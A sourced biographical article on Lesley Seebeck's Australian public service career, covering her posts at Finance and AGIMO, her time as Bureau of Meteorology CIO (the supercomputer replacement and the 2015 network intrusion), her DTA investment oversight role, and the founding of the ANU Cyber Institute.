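# Lesley Seebeck: a career in Australian government technology and at the ANU Cyber Institute

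## Education, early government posts and the Department of Finance, to 2014

Lesley Seebeck is an Australian former public servant who ran technology, and later oversaw spending on it, in several federal agencies. Those agencies draw their staff from the Australian Public Service (APS), the permanent and politically impartial workforce of the federal departments. From 2014 to 2017 she was chief information officer (CIO) of the Bureau of Meteorology, the national weather agency, where she was the executive responsible for computer systems, data and technology staff. In July 2018 she became the first chief executive of the Cyber Institute, a cyber security research body at the Australian National University (ANU).

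Seebeck's later career has the firmest dates. Most of them come from a short biography that the Australian Department of Defence (2019) published when she joined a naval advisory board. *DTA investment chief jumps to ANU*, from the technology news site iTnews, gives the month she joined the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the federal body that oversees government digital projects. The end date of her ANU post comes from a user-edited database entry, LittleSis' *Lesley Seebeck has a position (External Contributor) at Australian Strategic Policy Institute*. Her biographies list her employers before 2009 without dates.

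| Post | Dates | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Policy officer, Department of Defence | Before her time at Prime Minister and Cabinet | Unknown |
| Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Some part of 1991–96 | Approximate |
| Office of National Assessments | Not published | Unknown |
| Information technology and management consultant | Not published | Unknown |
| University of Queensland and Queensland University of Technology | Around 2005 | Approximate |
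| Department of Finance, earlier posts | 2009 to early 2013 | Approximate |
| Assistant secretary, ICT skills, capability and investment branch, Finance | About March 2013 to March 2014 | Approximate |
| Acting Australian Government CIO | From late 2013 or February 2014, to between March and May 2014 | Approximate |
| Head of digital government investment and assurance, Finance | About March to mid 2014 | Approximate |
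| CIO, Bureau of Meteorology | Mid 2014 to about September 2017 | Approximate |
| Chief investment and advisory officer, DTA | September 2017 to mid 2018 | Approximate |
| Chief executive, ANU Cyber Institute | 30 July 2018 to 2020 | Start exact, end approximate |

### Degrees and doctoral research

Seebeck has a bachelor's degree in applied science (physics), a master's in defence studies, a Master of Business Administration and a PhD in information technology. According to GovNews' *5 Minutes With… Bureau of Meteorology CIO Dr Lesley Seebeck* (2017), the doctorate "considered the temporal behaviour of complex adaptive systems". Neither that interview nor her official biography gives the universities, the years or the thesis title. LittleSis' user-edited entry *Paul Barnes* lists her as a student of UNSW Canberra, which teaches at the Australian Defence Force Academy. That would fit the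 defence studies degree, but the entry is weak evidence and does not specify which degree she took there.

A complex adaptive system has many parts that change their behaviour in response to one another, which makes the whole hard to predict from the parts. When an office adopts new software, for example, the staff change their habits to suit the program, the programmers change the program to suit the staff, and neither group can foresee the result. Kaplan and Seebeck (2001) applied this idea to arrangements of people and machines in *Harnessing complexity in CSCW*. CSCW, or computer-supported cooperative work, is the study of how people work together through computers. They argued that designers should look for what drives change in such a system and allow for adaptation they cannot predict. Seebeck and Simon Kaplan then examined the role of time in a 2004 conference paper, *Understanding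 Time in System Design*.

Seebeck, Kim and Kaplan published the fullest account of this research a year later in *Emergent Temporal Behaviour and Collaborative Work* (2005), which set out to explain why an Australian university could not get its new timetabling software to work. The university had awarded the contract in August 2003 to an American vendor with no customers outside North America. When the paper was written, the software was 21 months past its first due date and had missed four more delivery dates.

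Their explanation starts from the claim that parts of a system change at different speeds. A lecturer can rewrite a lecture in a week, while the academic year barely changes in decades. Changes can also accumulate, trigger further changes in neighbouring parts, or interfere with one another. The university, for instance, switched from yearly to half-yearly timetables to prepare for the new software, which gave its schools extra work at their busiest time. Parts that interact also tend to synchronise, and a strong enough rhythm will set the pace for everything around it, as producing the timetable did for the whole university.

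Seebeck and colleagues traced these effects by working upward from a single event (one lecture) to a repeated pattern (a lecture every Monday at ten), then to how patterns interlock over a semester, and finally to layers of the system that change at similar speeds. They did this separately for the Australian university's organisation, the scheduling software and the project itself. The comparison revealed a clash between two slow-changing layers. The software treated classes that repeated within a week as one block, with the same hour, room and teacher each time, but the university scheduled a lecture and its laboratory sessions independently. The vendor had built its assumption deep into the code. The university could not move its semesters, so a new system could be introduced at only two points in the year. Each side treated its own constraint as fixed and assumed the other's could change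 quickly.

Smaller problems made this worse. The software mishandled Australian dates, which put the day before the month, and the time difference left the two teams only four shared working days a week. Work went better when the vendor's staff came to Australia, but the improvement faded after they left. The paper advised the vendor to set the deadlines aside and rebuild the underlying assumptions slowly, because rushing had kept anyone from finding them.

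It is a persuasive reading of only one failure. One of Seebeck's co-authors did the 12 months of fieldwork, and the theory explains an outcome that the three already knew. They declined to examine why the university chose an unfinished product when two-thirds of Australian universities used a competing one. A reader could reasonably attribute much of the delay to that purchase. Seebeck and her colleagues call their design guidance tentative.

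The paper's subject closely matches the description of the thesis, so the paper very probably came out of the doctorate. Its title page lists Seebeck at both the University of Queensland and the Queensland University of Technology. One of them is the likeliest home of the PhD, though she has not said so in either of the interviews that touch on her career. GovNews wrote in 2017, before she joined the ANU, that she had worked at two universities, and the later biography on LittleSis lists three. The first two may be the Queensland universities, with the ANU as the third.

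### Defence, Prime Minister and Cabinet, and intelligence

Seebeck recalled in The Owl UC's *Q&A with Leslie Seebeck* that she joined the public service as a policy officer in the Department of Defence. Policy officers there prepare advice for ministers and senior officials.

She later moved, perhaps directly, to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which advises the prime minister and coordinates policy across the government. She says she worked there under Paul Keating, prime minister from December 1991 to March 1996, and recalls that he kept asking why Australia had no company like Philips, the Dutch electronics group. Defence was her first post, so she must have entered the public service by early 1996. She valued the discipline of writing for the government's most senior decision-makers, which taught her to argue precisely and clearly.

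For the rest of her early career, Policy Forum's contributor biography, *Lesley Seebeck*, lists the Office of National Assessments, a period as an information technology and management consultant in private industry, and the two universities. The Office of National Assessments analysed foreign political, strategic and economic developments for the prime minister and senior ministers until the Office of National Intelligence replaced it in 2018. Seebeck's position there, her consulting clients and the order of these jobs are unknown. The research papers date her university years to around 2001 to 2005, but several years before 2009 are still unaccounted for.

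Speaking to The Owl UC, Seebeck called her career path "a bit all over the place" and advised beginners not to copy it. She said she had not always been qualified for the jobs she took and had found that a useful challenge.

### The Department of Finance and AGIMO

Seebeck had been at the Department of Finance since 2009, according to iTnews' *BoM poaches Finance exec as new CIO*. Her posts there before 2013 are unknown. Finance, like Prime Minister and Cabinet, is a central agency, a department concerned with the government as a whole. Most departments run programs in one field, such as health or education. Finance helps prepare the federal budget and examines other departments' spending proposals.

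The Australian Government Information Management Office (AGIMO), part of the Department of Finance, set policy for the government's own use of information and communications technology (ICT). It had moved into the Finance portfolio in 2004, which gave it some influence over other agencies through central purchasing and budget advice, according to *ICT Skills in the Australian Public Service*. From 2005 its head, Ann Steward, was also the Australian Government Chief Information Officer (CIO). But departments kept their own CIOs, who made most of the practical decisions with their departmental heads. Delimiter (2014), a technology news site, judged that AGIMO had at times struggled to define its role.

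After Steward retired in late 2012, Finance split AGIMO's work in two from February 2013, as iTnews reported in *AGIMO split into two parts*. The office then had 229 staff. Glenn Archer became Government CIO, in charge of policy, and John Sheridan became chief technology officer, in charge of networks, online services and purchasing. Both men ranked one level below Steward. The Government CIO title had therefore lost much of its authority before Seebeck briefly held it.

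In the year to March 2014 Seebeck was assistant secretary of the ICT skills, capability and investment branch. An assistant secretary normally runs a branch and reports to the first assistant secretary in charge of the division. The branch's work included a long-standing concern, the government's shortage of technical staff. The Gershon report, a 2008 review of government technology, had called for action on the shortage, and AGIMO responded with measures including a graduate program and annual staff awards, according to iTnews' *Tech skills shortage the worst in federal govt*. Press reports of the time give Seebeck's titles but not what her branch did about skills or investment, so her results in this job are hard to judge.

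How long Seebeck acted as Government CIO is also uncertain. Archer's last day in the public service was 3 February 2014, according to the trade magazine CIO (2014). When Seebeck left Finance, iTnews wrote that she had acted in the role briefly after he resigned. But iTnews' *Glenn Archer resigns as Aus Govt CIO*, written when he quit, says he had been on leave since late 2013 and Seebeck was already standing in. The earlier report is probably right, because it is more specific and was written closer to the events. She was still temporarily leading AGIMO when iTnews' *Former Aus Govt CIO Archer joins Gartner* announced his new job, which would start on 19 May, so she may have been in charge for several months. During that time, AGIMO was working on a new technology strategy to match the election promises of the Coalition government, which had taken office in September 2013.

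Finance decided in March 2014 to abolish the CIO role, according to iTnews, but did not announce this until 7 May, when Chris Dale, a Finance official, told a technology conference in Sydney that the department would not replace Archer. Archer's duties went to Rosemary Deininger, first assistant secretary of a new division for efficiency, assurance and digital government. Intermedium's *Finance absorbs AGIMO, name is left in brackets* describes the division's three branches. The first dealt with efficiency in general. Marc Vickers ran the second, on digital strategy, and Seebeck ran the third, Digital Government Investment and Assurance. (iTnews printed the last word as "Insurance", evidently by mistake.) The AGIMO name appeared only in brackets after the titles of the two digital branches.

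Seebeck led the investment branch for about three months. Her title now included "assurance" instead of "skills". In government projects, assurance usually means checking whether a project is on course to deliver what was promised for the money. iTnews' *Australian Government abandons CIO role* describes the government's plans at the time for an audit of technology spending across departments, a public dashboard of project progress and a league table of each agency's spending. These plans were closely related to her branch's work, though iTnews does not say who was to carry them out. She returned to overseeing technology investment at the DTA in 2017.

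Delimiter attacked the government over the restructure for removing the public service's chief advocate for technology while giving agencies no new money for its digital promises. Sheridan told an industry forum that the change was one of "continuity, rather than change". He conceded that Deininger had no ICT background but thought her expertise in efficiency a good fit, because technology was a means to efficiency. The functions continued, but most of the people moved on. iTnews' *Defacto Aus Govt CIO leaves after six months* reported that by late October 2014 Seebeck had gone to the Bureau, Vickers was on secondment elsewhere and Deininger was leaving after six months. Finance denied that the upheaval had affected the government's technology agenda.

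Seebeck has described Finance as training in how organisations behave. The first lesson she gave in her interview with GovNews was to "follow the money". Resources shape what people do, she said, so to understand why an organisation works badly, one should trace where its funds go, then look at its people, culture and processes. She later wrote articles on government technology budgets. Her second lesson was to test assumptions, which might be unspoken, outdated or insightful, without thinking she knew better than the people doing the work. She also thought that much of the public service focused too much on inputs, such as staff numbers and spending, when it should first decide what outcome it wanted and judge value against that. She said a central agency lets an official see the whole system and the connections between departments, and she takes the same approach in her research. These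 are her own recollections from three years later, and they are better evidence of her thinking than of her performance.

In the same interview she described herself as "technically not an IT person". She had a doctorate in information technology, but her research dealt with how organisations and their systems change, and she had not come up through technical jobs. She told The Owl UC that she knew enough to ask the right questions. In mid 2014 she moved to the Bureau of Meteorology, where her work would include replacing the forecasting supercomputer.

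## Chief information officer at the Bureau of Meteorology, 2014–2017

Seebeck took charge of the Bureau's information systems and services division in mid-2014. The division ran the agency's computing and communications, developed and centralised its applications, and brought in new technology, according to iTnews. Her predecessor, Rob Lovery, had resigned in February after four years in the job.

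Seebeck also appeared at Senate Estimates hearings, where Australian senators question officials about spending and administration. She told GovNews that she prepared by asking herself what the public and the senators would want to know. She said the hearings could be combative, but she regarded them as a core part of democracy. In the same interview, she compared her approach to an architect's, saying she wanted to build capability that would last, find good people, let them get on with the work and hold them accountable for it.

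Seebeck inherited two large projects, a national water information system that had already failed once and the replacement of the supercomputer used for the Bureau's forecasts.

### The water information system

During the drought of the 2000s, Australian governments lacked reliable national figures on how much water the country had. The Water Act 2007 gave the Bureau the job of collecting data from more than 200 water authorities, utilities and other bodies. The Australian Water Resources Information System (AWRIS) was to store the data and make it usable.

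The Bureau launched AWRIS in October 2010 and shut it down in September 2013, according to iTnews' *Weather bureau forced to dump water data project*. The design was so complex that staff could not make major changes without the original consultant. They also could not easily delete or correct old data, so duplicates accumulated. The main contract was initially worth at least $2.5 million a year, but four changes within 18 months raised the cost of the first two years to more than $15.4 million.

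The Australian National Audit Office traced the failure to unclear requirements, weak governance and repeated changes of design. By June 2013 the Bureau had spent $38.5 million on AWRIS and related systems, which the auditors considered out of proportion to what it had got. All of this happened before Seebeck arrived. (The rigid design resembled that of the timetabling software in her 2005 paper.)

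She inherited the replacement, AWRIS 2, which used an off-the-shelf product and missed its due date of December 2014. In the Bureau of Meteorology's *Improving Water Information Programme Progress Report* (2015), deputy director Graham Hawke described the new data warehouse, the system's central store, as "back on track after some initial difficulties". The Bureau had finished designing the warehouse in 2014, the same year it opened Water Data Online, a public website with river levels and flows from more than 3,200 monitoring stations.

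By the end of 2015 the new warehouse held more than 6 million of the over 33 million files the Bureau had received, according to the Bureau of Meteorology's *Improving Water Information Programme Progress Report* (2016). It had still not replaced the old system, so the project was at least a year late. The Bureau's undated web page *Australian Water Resources Information System (AWRIS)* lists a data warehouse among the system's working parts. This suggests the Bureau did finish the project, but it is unclear whether it did so before Seebeck left. Her share of the responsibility for the delay is also unclear, since Hawke's side of the agency reported on the water program as a whole.

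### Why a weather agency needs a supercomputer

A forecast begins with observations from weather stations, balloons, radars, ships and satellites. In 2015 the Bureau collected about one terabyte of data a day and expected this to grow by 30 per cent every 18 months to two years, according to iTnews' *Cray to build Australia's biggest supercomputer*. A new Japanese satellite, Himawari-8, supplied a billion observation points a day.

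The computer combines these observations with its previous forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere at every point on a three-dimensional grid. A numerical model, a program based on the physics of air and water, then calculates what conditions at each point will be a short time later. It repeats this step until it reaches the end of the forecast period, hours or days ahead. Forecasters use the results to prepare forecasts and warnings.

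A finer grid can show more precisely where a storm will hit, but it requires much more calculation. Halving the distance between grid points quadruples the number of points needed to cover the same area. The model must also use time steps about half as long to stay accurate, so a run takes roughly eight times as much calculation. By the same rule, going from a 4 km grid to a 1.5 km grid takes about 19 times as much.

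The results also have to arrive in time to be useful. *Supercomputer Programme* (Pugh, Seebeck and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from tsunami warnings. Simulating 24 hours of a tsunami's movement took about an hour, too long to do during a real event, so the Bureau relied on scenarios it had calculated in advance. Two programmers spent six weeks rewriting the software to share the work among many processors. The time fell to 262 seconds on 24 processor cores and to 22 seconds on eight graphics chips, which made it practical to simulate a tsunami while it was still crossing the ocean.

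### Replacing the supercomputer

The Bureau had started looking for a new computer in 2013, and the federal government announced the funding in May 2014. Seebeck therefore inherited an approved project and had to get the computer bought, installed and running. She told GovNews that the old one was already "beyond life" and that the Bureau "absolutely had to get it right".

When she was appointed, iTnews described the Bureau's existing Oracle/Sun system as 576 linked computers rated at around 49 teraflops (trillion calculations a second). The Bureau wanted to beat Raijin, a government research supercomputer with a peak speed of 1.2 petaflops, or 1,200 teraflops. In July 2015 it chose the American manufacturer Cray, whose XC40 system offered a peak of 1.6 petaflops. That would make it the fastest computer in Australia, according to The Register's *Bureau of Meteorology picks Cray-zy fast 1.6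 petaflop supercomputer* (2015). It was a third faster than Raijin, although iTnews reported that the Bureau had asked for 50 per cent more power.

The Bureau said the new machine, Australis, would have about 16 times the capacity of the old one. Pugh and colleagues' figures for sustained performance, which measures speed on real work instead of the theoretical maximum, support this. Australis scored 253 and its predecessor 16. Dividing Australis's 1.6 petaflops by the old machine's 49 teraflops gives a ratio of about 33, but the 49-teraflop rating was probably out of date. The Register put the Bureau's 2010 machine at 4,600 cores, while Pugh and colleagues list 6,912 for the one retired in October 2016, so it had evidently been upgraded. Australis typically used about four times as much electricity as its predecessor.

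Pugh, the supercomputer program's director, and his co-authors set out what the Bureau hoped to do with the extra speed:

| | 2014 system | Plans for 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, distance between grid points | 40 km | 25 km, later 10 km |
| Regional model | 12 km | 12 km, later 4.5 km |
| City model | 4 km | 1.5 km |
| City forecast updates per day | 4 | Up to 24 |
| Length of tropical cyclone forecasts | 3 days | 5 days |
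| Ensemble forecasts | None | Global, city and cyclone models |

An ensemble forecast runs a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If the runs agree, forecasters can be more confident in the result. Seebeck had told iTnews in 2015 that the city model would reach 1 km by 2020, so the later target of 1.5 km was a little more modest. Much of the plan depended on an upgrade scheduled for 2018, after she had left.

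Connolly reported in CIO Australia that the program also raised the capacity of the links between the Bureau's two data centres from 80 to 200 gigabits a second. The Bureau bought a smaller Cray, separate from the main computer, to develop forecasting software, and began to automate the testing and installation of new versions. Staff had previously done more of this by hand, which took longer and introduced errors.

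### "On time and on budget"

iTnews' *Supercomputer CIO wins Fed Govt Benchmarks gong* (2017), which announced an award to Seebeck from iTnews itself, says she delivered the supercomputer "on time and on budget". The dates support "on time". When the Bureau signed the contract, it promised delivery in mid-2016, according to the Bureau of Meteorology's *New supercomputer to supercharge weather warnings and forecasts*. It commissioned Australis in June 2016, as GovTech Review's *Supercomputer success at BOM* (2016) reported, and moved its forecasting to the new machine in September. The Bureau expected forecasts to start improving only from January 2017.

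Whether the project was on budget is harder to check. The Bureau valued the contract at US$59 million, about A$77 million at the time, which covered the computer, installation, maintenance to 2021 and the mid-life upgrade. Cray valued it at up to $53 million in its announcement, in StorageNewsletter's *Cray Signs $53 Million Contract for HPC at Australia’s Bureau of Meteorology* (2015). The Register reported that the government had allocated only about A$50 million in 2014 and that the project needed another A$27 million. If so, "on budget" can only mean that the Bureau kept to the contract price, not the first allocation. But Pugh and colleagues put the project's allocation at US$59 million, the full contract price.

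The project produced a working machine on schedule. Nothing suggests that it overspent, but the claim about the budget is unconfirmed, and no audit of the cost seems to be public. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Review of selected reports*, the Bureau's chief executive, Andrew Johnson, listed the successful installation and operation of Australis among the year's achievements in the 2016–17 annual report, but this was the agency's assessment of its own work.

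Seebeck was named Federal Government CIO of the Year on 21 February 2017, according to the date on iTnews' list of winners, though her Policy Forum biography lists the month as March. iTnews, a trade publication, ran the award as one category of its Benchmark Awards for technology executives in business and government. A different executive won the overall CIO of the year prize. The other contenders in her category included John Sheridan, her former colleague at Finance, for a shared system for government websites, and Ramez Katf of the Australian Taxation Office, for an online tax return.

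In her acceptance speech, Seebeck thanked Pugh, program manager Matt Parker and the Bureau's researchers and forecasters, and called the project "an enterprise effort". She later told GovNews that it had succeeded because of a strong team, a supportive vendor, strict budget control and a willingness to make hard decisions.

### The 2015 intrusion

While the Bureau was choosing its supercomputer, it was dealing with a foreign spy service in its network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *ACSC Threat Report 2016* gives the fullest official account. The Centre brings together cyber staff from several agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for protecting government networks.

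In 2015 the Directorate detected suspicious activity from two computers at the Bureau. Investigators found a remote access tool, which lets an outsider control a computer from a distance. It was of a type popular with state-sponsored hackers and had also turned up in other government networks. The intruder had searched for documents, copied an unknown number and probably stolen them.

The intruder had also tried to reach at least six computers beyond the first two, including domain controllers, the servers that check passwords and control access to the network. Investigators found a program for extracting passwords and evidence that the intruder had misused at least one administrator account. The Centre concluded that every password on the network was probably compromised by the time the investigation began. The intruder had used other tools to map the network and to change the dates on files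 to help hide the intruder's software.

The breach became public on 2 December 2015, when the ABC, the national broadcaster, reported it. Unnamed officials blamed China and said repairs would cost millions of dollars, according to The New Daily's *China blamed for ‘cyber attack’* (2015). One of the Bureau's systems was linked to the Department of Defence in Canberra, and Fortune (2015) reported that the breach might have reached Defence and other agencies. The government replied that it did not discuss specific incidents and that the Bureau's services were working normally. A commentator in The Mandarin's *BoM* used this reply as an example of how not to respond to a major breach. Rob Vertessy, the Bureau's director, later refused to confirm or deny the reports at a Senate hearing, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

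The government first publicly acknowledged the breach on 21 April 2016, when Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull launched a $230 million national cyber security strategy. He confirmed a "significant cyber intrusion" at the Bureau, "first discovered early last year", according to the ABC's *Bureau of Meteorology target of 2015 cyber attack*. *Australia admits government hack attacks, boosts cyber security* (2016) noted that he did not blame China.

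The Centre published its findings on 12 October, attributing the main compromise to a foreign intelligence service without naming the country. Dan Tehan, the minister assisting Turnbull, said the omission was deliberate, according to DW's *Australia sees foreign hand in cyberbreach* (2016). The Chinese government had denied involvement. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists China as the suspected sponsor in its database entry *Network compromise at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology*, but the entry dates from the original press reports and adds no independent evidence. The public case against China therefore rests on what unnamed officials told journalists.

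By the Australian government's definition, the Bureau was a victim of espionage rather than a cyber attack, the term most headlines used. The government defines a cyber attack as an act that manipulates, disrupts or destroys computers or data and seriously compromises national security, stability or prosperity. The Centre avoids the term for this kind of case and said that Australia had never suffered a cyber attack.

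### Responsibility for the Bureau's security

When Seebeck moved to the ANU in 2018, iTnews credited her with leading the response to the intrusion. Create Digital, an engineering magazine's website, did the same in 2019. She plausibly led the Bureau's side of the work, since she was the executive in charge of its computer systems. But neither outlet describes what she did, and the Directorate handled the detection and technical investigation.

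The Centre reported that the Bureau's security controls were too weak to stop even common criminal software. Investigators had found CryptoLocker, a program that locks files until the victim pays a ransom, and judged it the most serious threat to the Bureau's data and its ability to keep operating.

Seebeck had been in the job for well under a year when the intrusion came to light. The first break-in may have happened before she arrived, but its date is not public. The Bureau later attributed its weaknesses partly to "a lack of sustained investment", according to iTnews' *BoM's seven-year technology transformation cost $866m*. An agency's network takes years to fall that far behind, so she probably inherited most of the problem.

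The pace of the repairs is a fairer test of her own work, but the evidence is mixed. iTnews' *Bureau of Meteorology hunts new CISO* reports that Suthagar Seevaratnam joined from Defence as chief information security officer in August 2016, more than a year after the discovery. Two months later the Centre wrote that putting the Directorate's standard protections in place "will significantly improve" the Bureau's security. iTnews' *ASD reveals how the Bureau of Meteorology was hacked* took this to mean that the Bureau had already adopted them. The Centre's wording is unclear on this point, and the Centre was still working with the Bureau on further recommendations.

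Seebeck told Create Digital what she had learned from the intrusion. Her first lesson was to take responsibility for the problem, because "there is nothing to be gained from denial" or from playing down what it means for the organisation. She warned that people may not be grateful at first, while they are still in shock. Her second lesson was to ask for help, since few organisations have all the expertise they need. She also advised leaders to decide what most needs protection and to look after their staff.

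This is sensible advice, though her warning against denial is somewhat at odds with the Bureau's refusal for months to confirm the breach. The Bureau was following a government-wide practice, and the decision was not hers. She also seems to have been thinking more about an organisation's own staff than about the press.

The same article wrongly calls her the former head of the Bureau, and Connolly repeats the mistake in a later profile for ADAPT, a technology events company, calling her the Bureau's chief executive. Vertessy and then Johnson held that position. GovTech Review gave her rank in 2016 as deputy director.

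### The rebuilding program

In February 2016 Vertessy said the Bureau would use the infrastructure work around the new supercomputer to improve security, according to Computerworld's *RAT malware used to compromise Bureau of Meteorology network*. Major technology failures in 2015 and early 2016 had added to the damage from the intrusion, and the government agreed to fund a much larger rebuilding program called ROBUST.

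After becoming the Bureau's chief executive, Minchin (2025) gave a full account of the program in *CEO opening statement to the Senate Estimates Committee*. The government provided $91.5 million in the 2017–18 budget, $346.9 million the next year and $350 million in 2020–21. The program closed in July 2024, a year late, at a cost of $866 million, which was $78 million more than planned. The Bureau then spent another $47 million on unfinished work, which ended in November 2025.

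The money paid for two new data centres in separate locations, a backup supercomputer, safer connections for exchanging data with other countries, and multi-factor authentication. It also paid for new radars, flood warning equipment and a $96 million website that drew public complaints. The intrusion was one of the main reasons for the program, but not all of the $866 million was spent on responding to it.

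Seebeck was still CIO when the government announced the first and smallest round of funding in 2017. Her part in designing the program or making the case for it is unknown. She left for the DTA that September, and her successors were responsible for nearly all of the rebuilding.

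## The Digital Transformation Agency and the ANU Cyber Institute, 2017–2020

Seebeck joined the DTA in September 2017 as chief investment and advisory officer, a job that resembled her last one at Finance. According to iTnews, she replaced Radi Kovacevic as head of the agency's digital investment management office, which monitored the federal government's largest technology projects.

### The investment office

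The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) grew out of the Digital Transformation Office in 2016 and added the investment office in February 2017. The agency's *A new Digital Investment Management Office for the DTA* (2017) describes the office's first task as reviewing the $6.2 billion the government spent on technology each year and reporting on the costs, benefits, risks and status of every project worth more than $10 million.

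The office asked agencies to assess their own projects and used the answers to sort the projects into three categories. It would "engage" with those that most needed oversight, "monitor" others less closely and "observe" the rest. iTnews' *The DTA has a half-billion dollar watchlist of IT projects* explained that the DTA wanted to avoid labels such as "high" or "critical" risk, but iTnews was soon calling the "engage" projects high-risk.

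In May 2017 the portfolio contained 55 projects worth $5.7 billion. The office had identified 294 critical business systems, according to iTnews' *Inside the DTA's $6bn govt IT watchlist*. Eleven of the 92 agencies had not answered its request for information, including ASIO (the domestic security service) and ASIS (the foreign intelligence service).

The review covered only current projects, which left out two of the year's biggest controversies. The Australian Taxation Office's website kept crashing, and the Department of Human Services was running "robo-debt", an automated program that compared welfare recipients' records with tax data and demanded repayment of supposed debts. The DTA said neither was a project at the time, so nobody had reported them.

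By August the portfolio had grown to 72 projects worth $7.24 billion. Seebeck told Senate Estimates late in 2017 that her office was most closely involved with 17 of them, and that all the agencies had now responded. Because she had only recently started, much of the work of getting those responses probably came before her.

iTnews' *The Commonwealth's 17 high-risk IT projects* shows that most of the 17 were listed because they were large, complex or important. A new desktop computer system for Defence, for example, was on track but had a big budget and would take several years. The DTA listed only one project for "worsening overall status", a national system for managing apprenticeships that was almost 18 months late.

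The list also included ROBUST, the rebuilding program at Seebeck's former agency, the Bureau of Meteorology. It also covered shared government platforms that the DTA itself was developing. It is unknown how the DTA dealt with these overlaps.

Seebeck described the office's work in a Digital Transformation Agency blog post, *Oversight delivers early insights* (2017). Her staff occasionally advised some "engage" projects, while for others they sat on the governing board, supplied specialists or worked inside the project team. They also assessed new proposals and made recommendations to the government. By November they had assessed 16 that year, together worth more than $2 billion, and were working with more than 16 agencies on proposals for the next budget. The office probably had the most influence at the proposal stage, because agencies still needed the government's money.

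### The limits of its powers

The DTA was not a regulator and had no legal authority to give orders to other agencies, which remained accountable for their own projects. It also depended on what agencies reported about themselves, and its chief executive, Gavin Slater, told Estimates that it was relying on their integrity. These limits mattered in two projects that failed.

The apprenticeship system was supposed to register training contracts and handle payments to apprentices. The DTA "invited itself" into the project to bring it back under control, according to iTnews' *DTA intervenes to save $20m apprentice IT system*. iTnews' *Education spends $18m building problem-ridden apprentice IT system* reported that the Department of Education hired the consultancy PwC to review the project after it was added to the "engage" list. In April 2018, PwC found serious weaknesses in the department's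 practices, and the department halted the project on 18 May, according to the Parliament of Australia.

The head of the department apologised and accepted that poor project management had contributed. InnovationAus' *Slater returns to estimates heat* reported that when a senator called the project a "complete fiasco", Slater replied that the agencies were accountable for delivery. The DTA had correctly identified that the project was in trouble but could not rescue it.

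The DTA's handling of a national biometrics database was less impressive. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission had planned the database to replace the national fingerprint system, but abandoned it in June 2018 at a cost of $34 million. The Commission had consistently rated the project amber/red in its reports to the DTA. iTnews' *Questions over DTA's govt-wide IT oversight function* says the DTA tried to follow this up mostly by email and phone.

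Slater's successor, Randall Brugeaud, told senators in early 2019 that the DTA could increase its involvement in troubled projects. He said it had done so very late in this case because the Commission had changed its own rating late in the program. Senator Jenny McAllister of the opposition Labor Party saw a structural problem in the DTA's role, but Brugeaud denied there was one. The auditor-general had severely criticised the project but not the DTA. Some of the Commission's warnings probably reached the investment office while Seebeck was in charge, though what she knew or did about them is not public.

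The government later made this scrutiny more formal. Since mid-2021, agencies have had to submit technology proposals for assessment under an investment oversight framework, according to iTnews' *DTA, cabinet put extra focus on agency tech projects*.

### The Senate inquiry and the move to the ANU

On 7 May 2018 Seebeck gave evidence to a Senate inquiry into digital government services. She said a key element of digital transformation was to put the user "absolutely dead centre" in the work of every department and in every new proposal. She added that governments had not traditionally worked that way.

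The Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee published its inquiry report, *Digital delivery of government services*, on 27 June 2018. The committee quoted Seebeck's remark and argued that robo-debt was difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with it. It blamed this inconsistency on the lack of a central vision for digital transformation, and wanted a properly resourced and empowered agency to provide one. It considered the DTA's standards and guidance useful but found that the DTA had played only a minor part in the troubled projects the inquiry examined. Other departments controlled policy on cyber security and data.

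The committee also noted that the biometrics project was not on the DTA's watchlist of at-risk projects. The Commission was sending the DTA status reports, so the project was probably in the wider portfolio but not in the "engage" category. The committee called for shared measures of digital performance across departments, more attention to users' experience and regular independent audits of technology contracts.

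Labor and Greens senators held the majority on the committee, and the government's senators wrote a dissenting report. Verona Burgess (2018), in *Sidelined and toothless, is the DTA no longer the disruptor some want*, thought an old argument about central control had distracted from the administrative reasons digital transformation was struggling. But the two sides agreed on the basic facts. Slater and Brugeaud also said the DTA did not control other agencies' projects. They considered this the proper division of responsibility, while the committee's majority considered it a weakness.

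In June, about nine months after Seebeck joined the DTA, the ANU announced that she would run its Cyber Institute. A week earlier, the DTA had announced that Slater would leave at the end of the month. It had not yet arranged a replacement for Seebeck. Neither the university nor the press linked the two departures. Seebeck gave no reason for leaving, but said she was pleased to help build national capability in an important field (OpenGov Asia, 2018).

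### The founding of the Cyber Institute

The ANU had announced the institute on 29 October 2017, while the minister Dan Tehan was leading an Australian cyber security delegation to Israel. Rory Medcalf, head of the university's National Security College, said trusted cooperation between government, business and universities had helped make Israel a cyber power. He considered this an instructive model for the institute, according to OpenGov Asia. He also presented the institute as building on the government's 2016 cyber security strategy.

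The university wanted to combine research from several disciplines. Medcalf hoped the institute would also train the cyber specialists that government and industry needed, as Technology Decisions' *Nation-first Cyber Institute to open at ANU* (2017) reported.

The National Security College and the College of Engineering and Computer Science were originally meant to manage the institute together, but by 2019 it was part of the engineering college and had a partnership with the National Security College, according to Marie Johnson's *Australian National University (ANU) Cyber Institute Advisory Board* (2019).

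Johnson joined the institute's first advisory board in April 2019. Brian Schmidt, the university's vice-chancellor, chaired it. The board advised Seebeck on the institute's direction, business plan and investments.

According to the ANU College of Engineering and Computer Science's *Managing Change Proposal* (2020), the institute was one of the college's three "innovation institutes", which were meant to work like start-ups and have a limited life. The college was then expanding under a program called Reimagine, for which the university approved $350 million over 15 years in December 2018. Elanor Huntington, the college's dean, expected Seebeck to help shape its teaching and research. The institute's budget and staff numbers do not seem to be public.

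### Aims and output

Seebeck started as chief executive of the ANU Cyber Institute on 30 July 2018, according to Periscope's *The Convergence Puzzle*. She was also Professor in the Practice of Cybersecurity. She told Create Digital that she wanted the institute to look for and create opportunities in cyber, as well as study the threats. She hoped to see, within a couple of years, a practical concept of cyber security that would protect democratic freedoms and a market economy.

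She also said that cyber was "80 per cent about people", a figure she raised to 90 per cent in a later interview with The Owl UC. She used these figures, which were not measurements, to make the point that people design, build, pay for and operate technology, and that other people use it against them. This was close to her earlier research approach to people and machines. It also informed her argument that state and local governments, businesses and civil society all had responsibilities and could not leave the whole burden to federal taxpayers.

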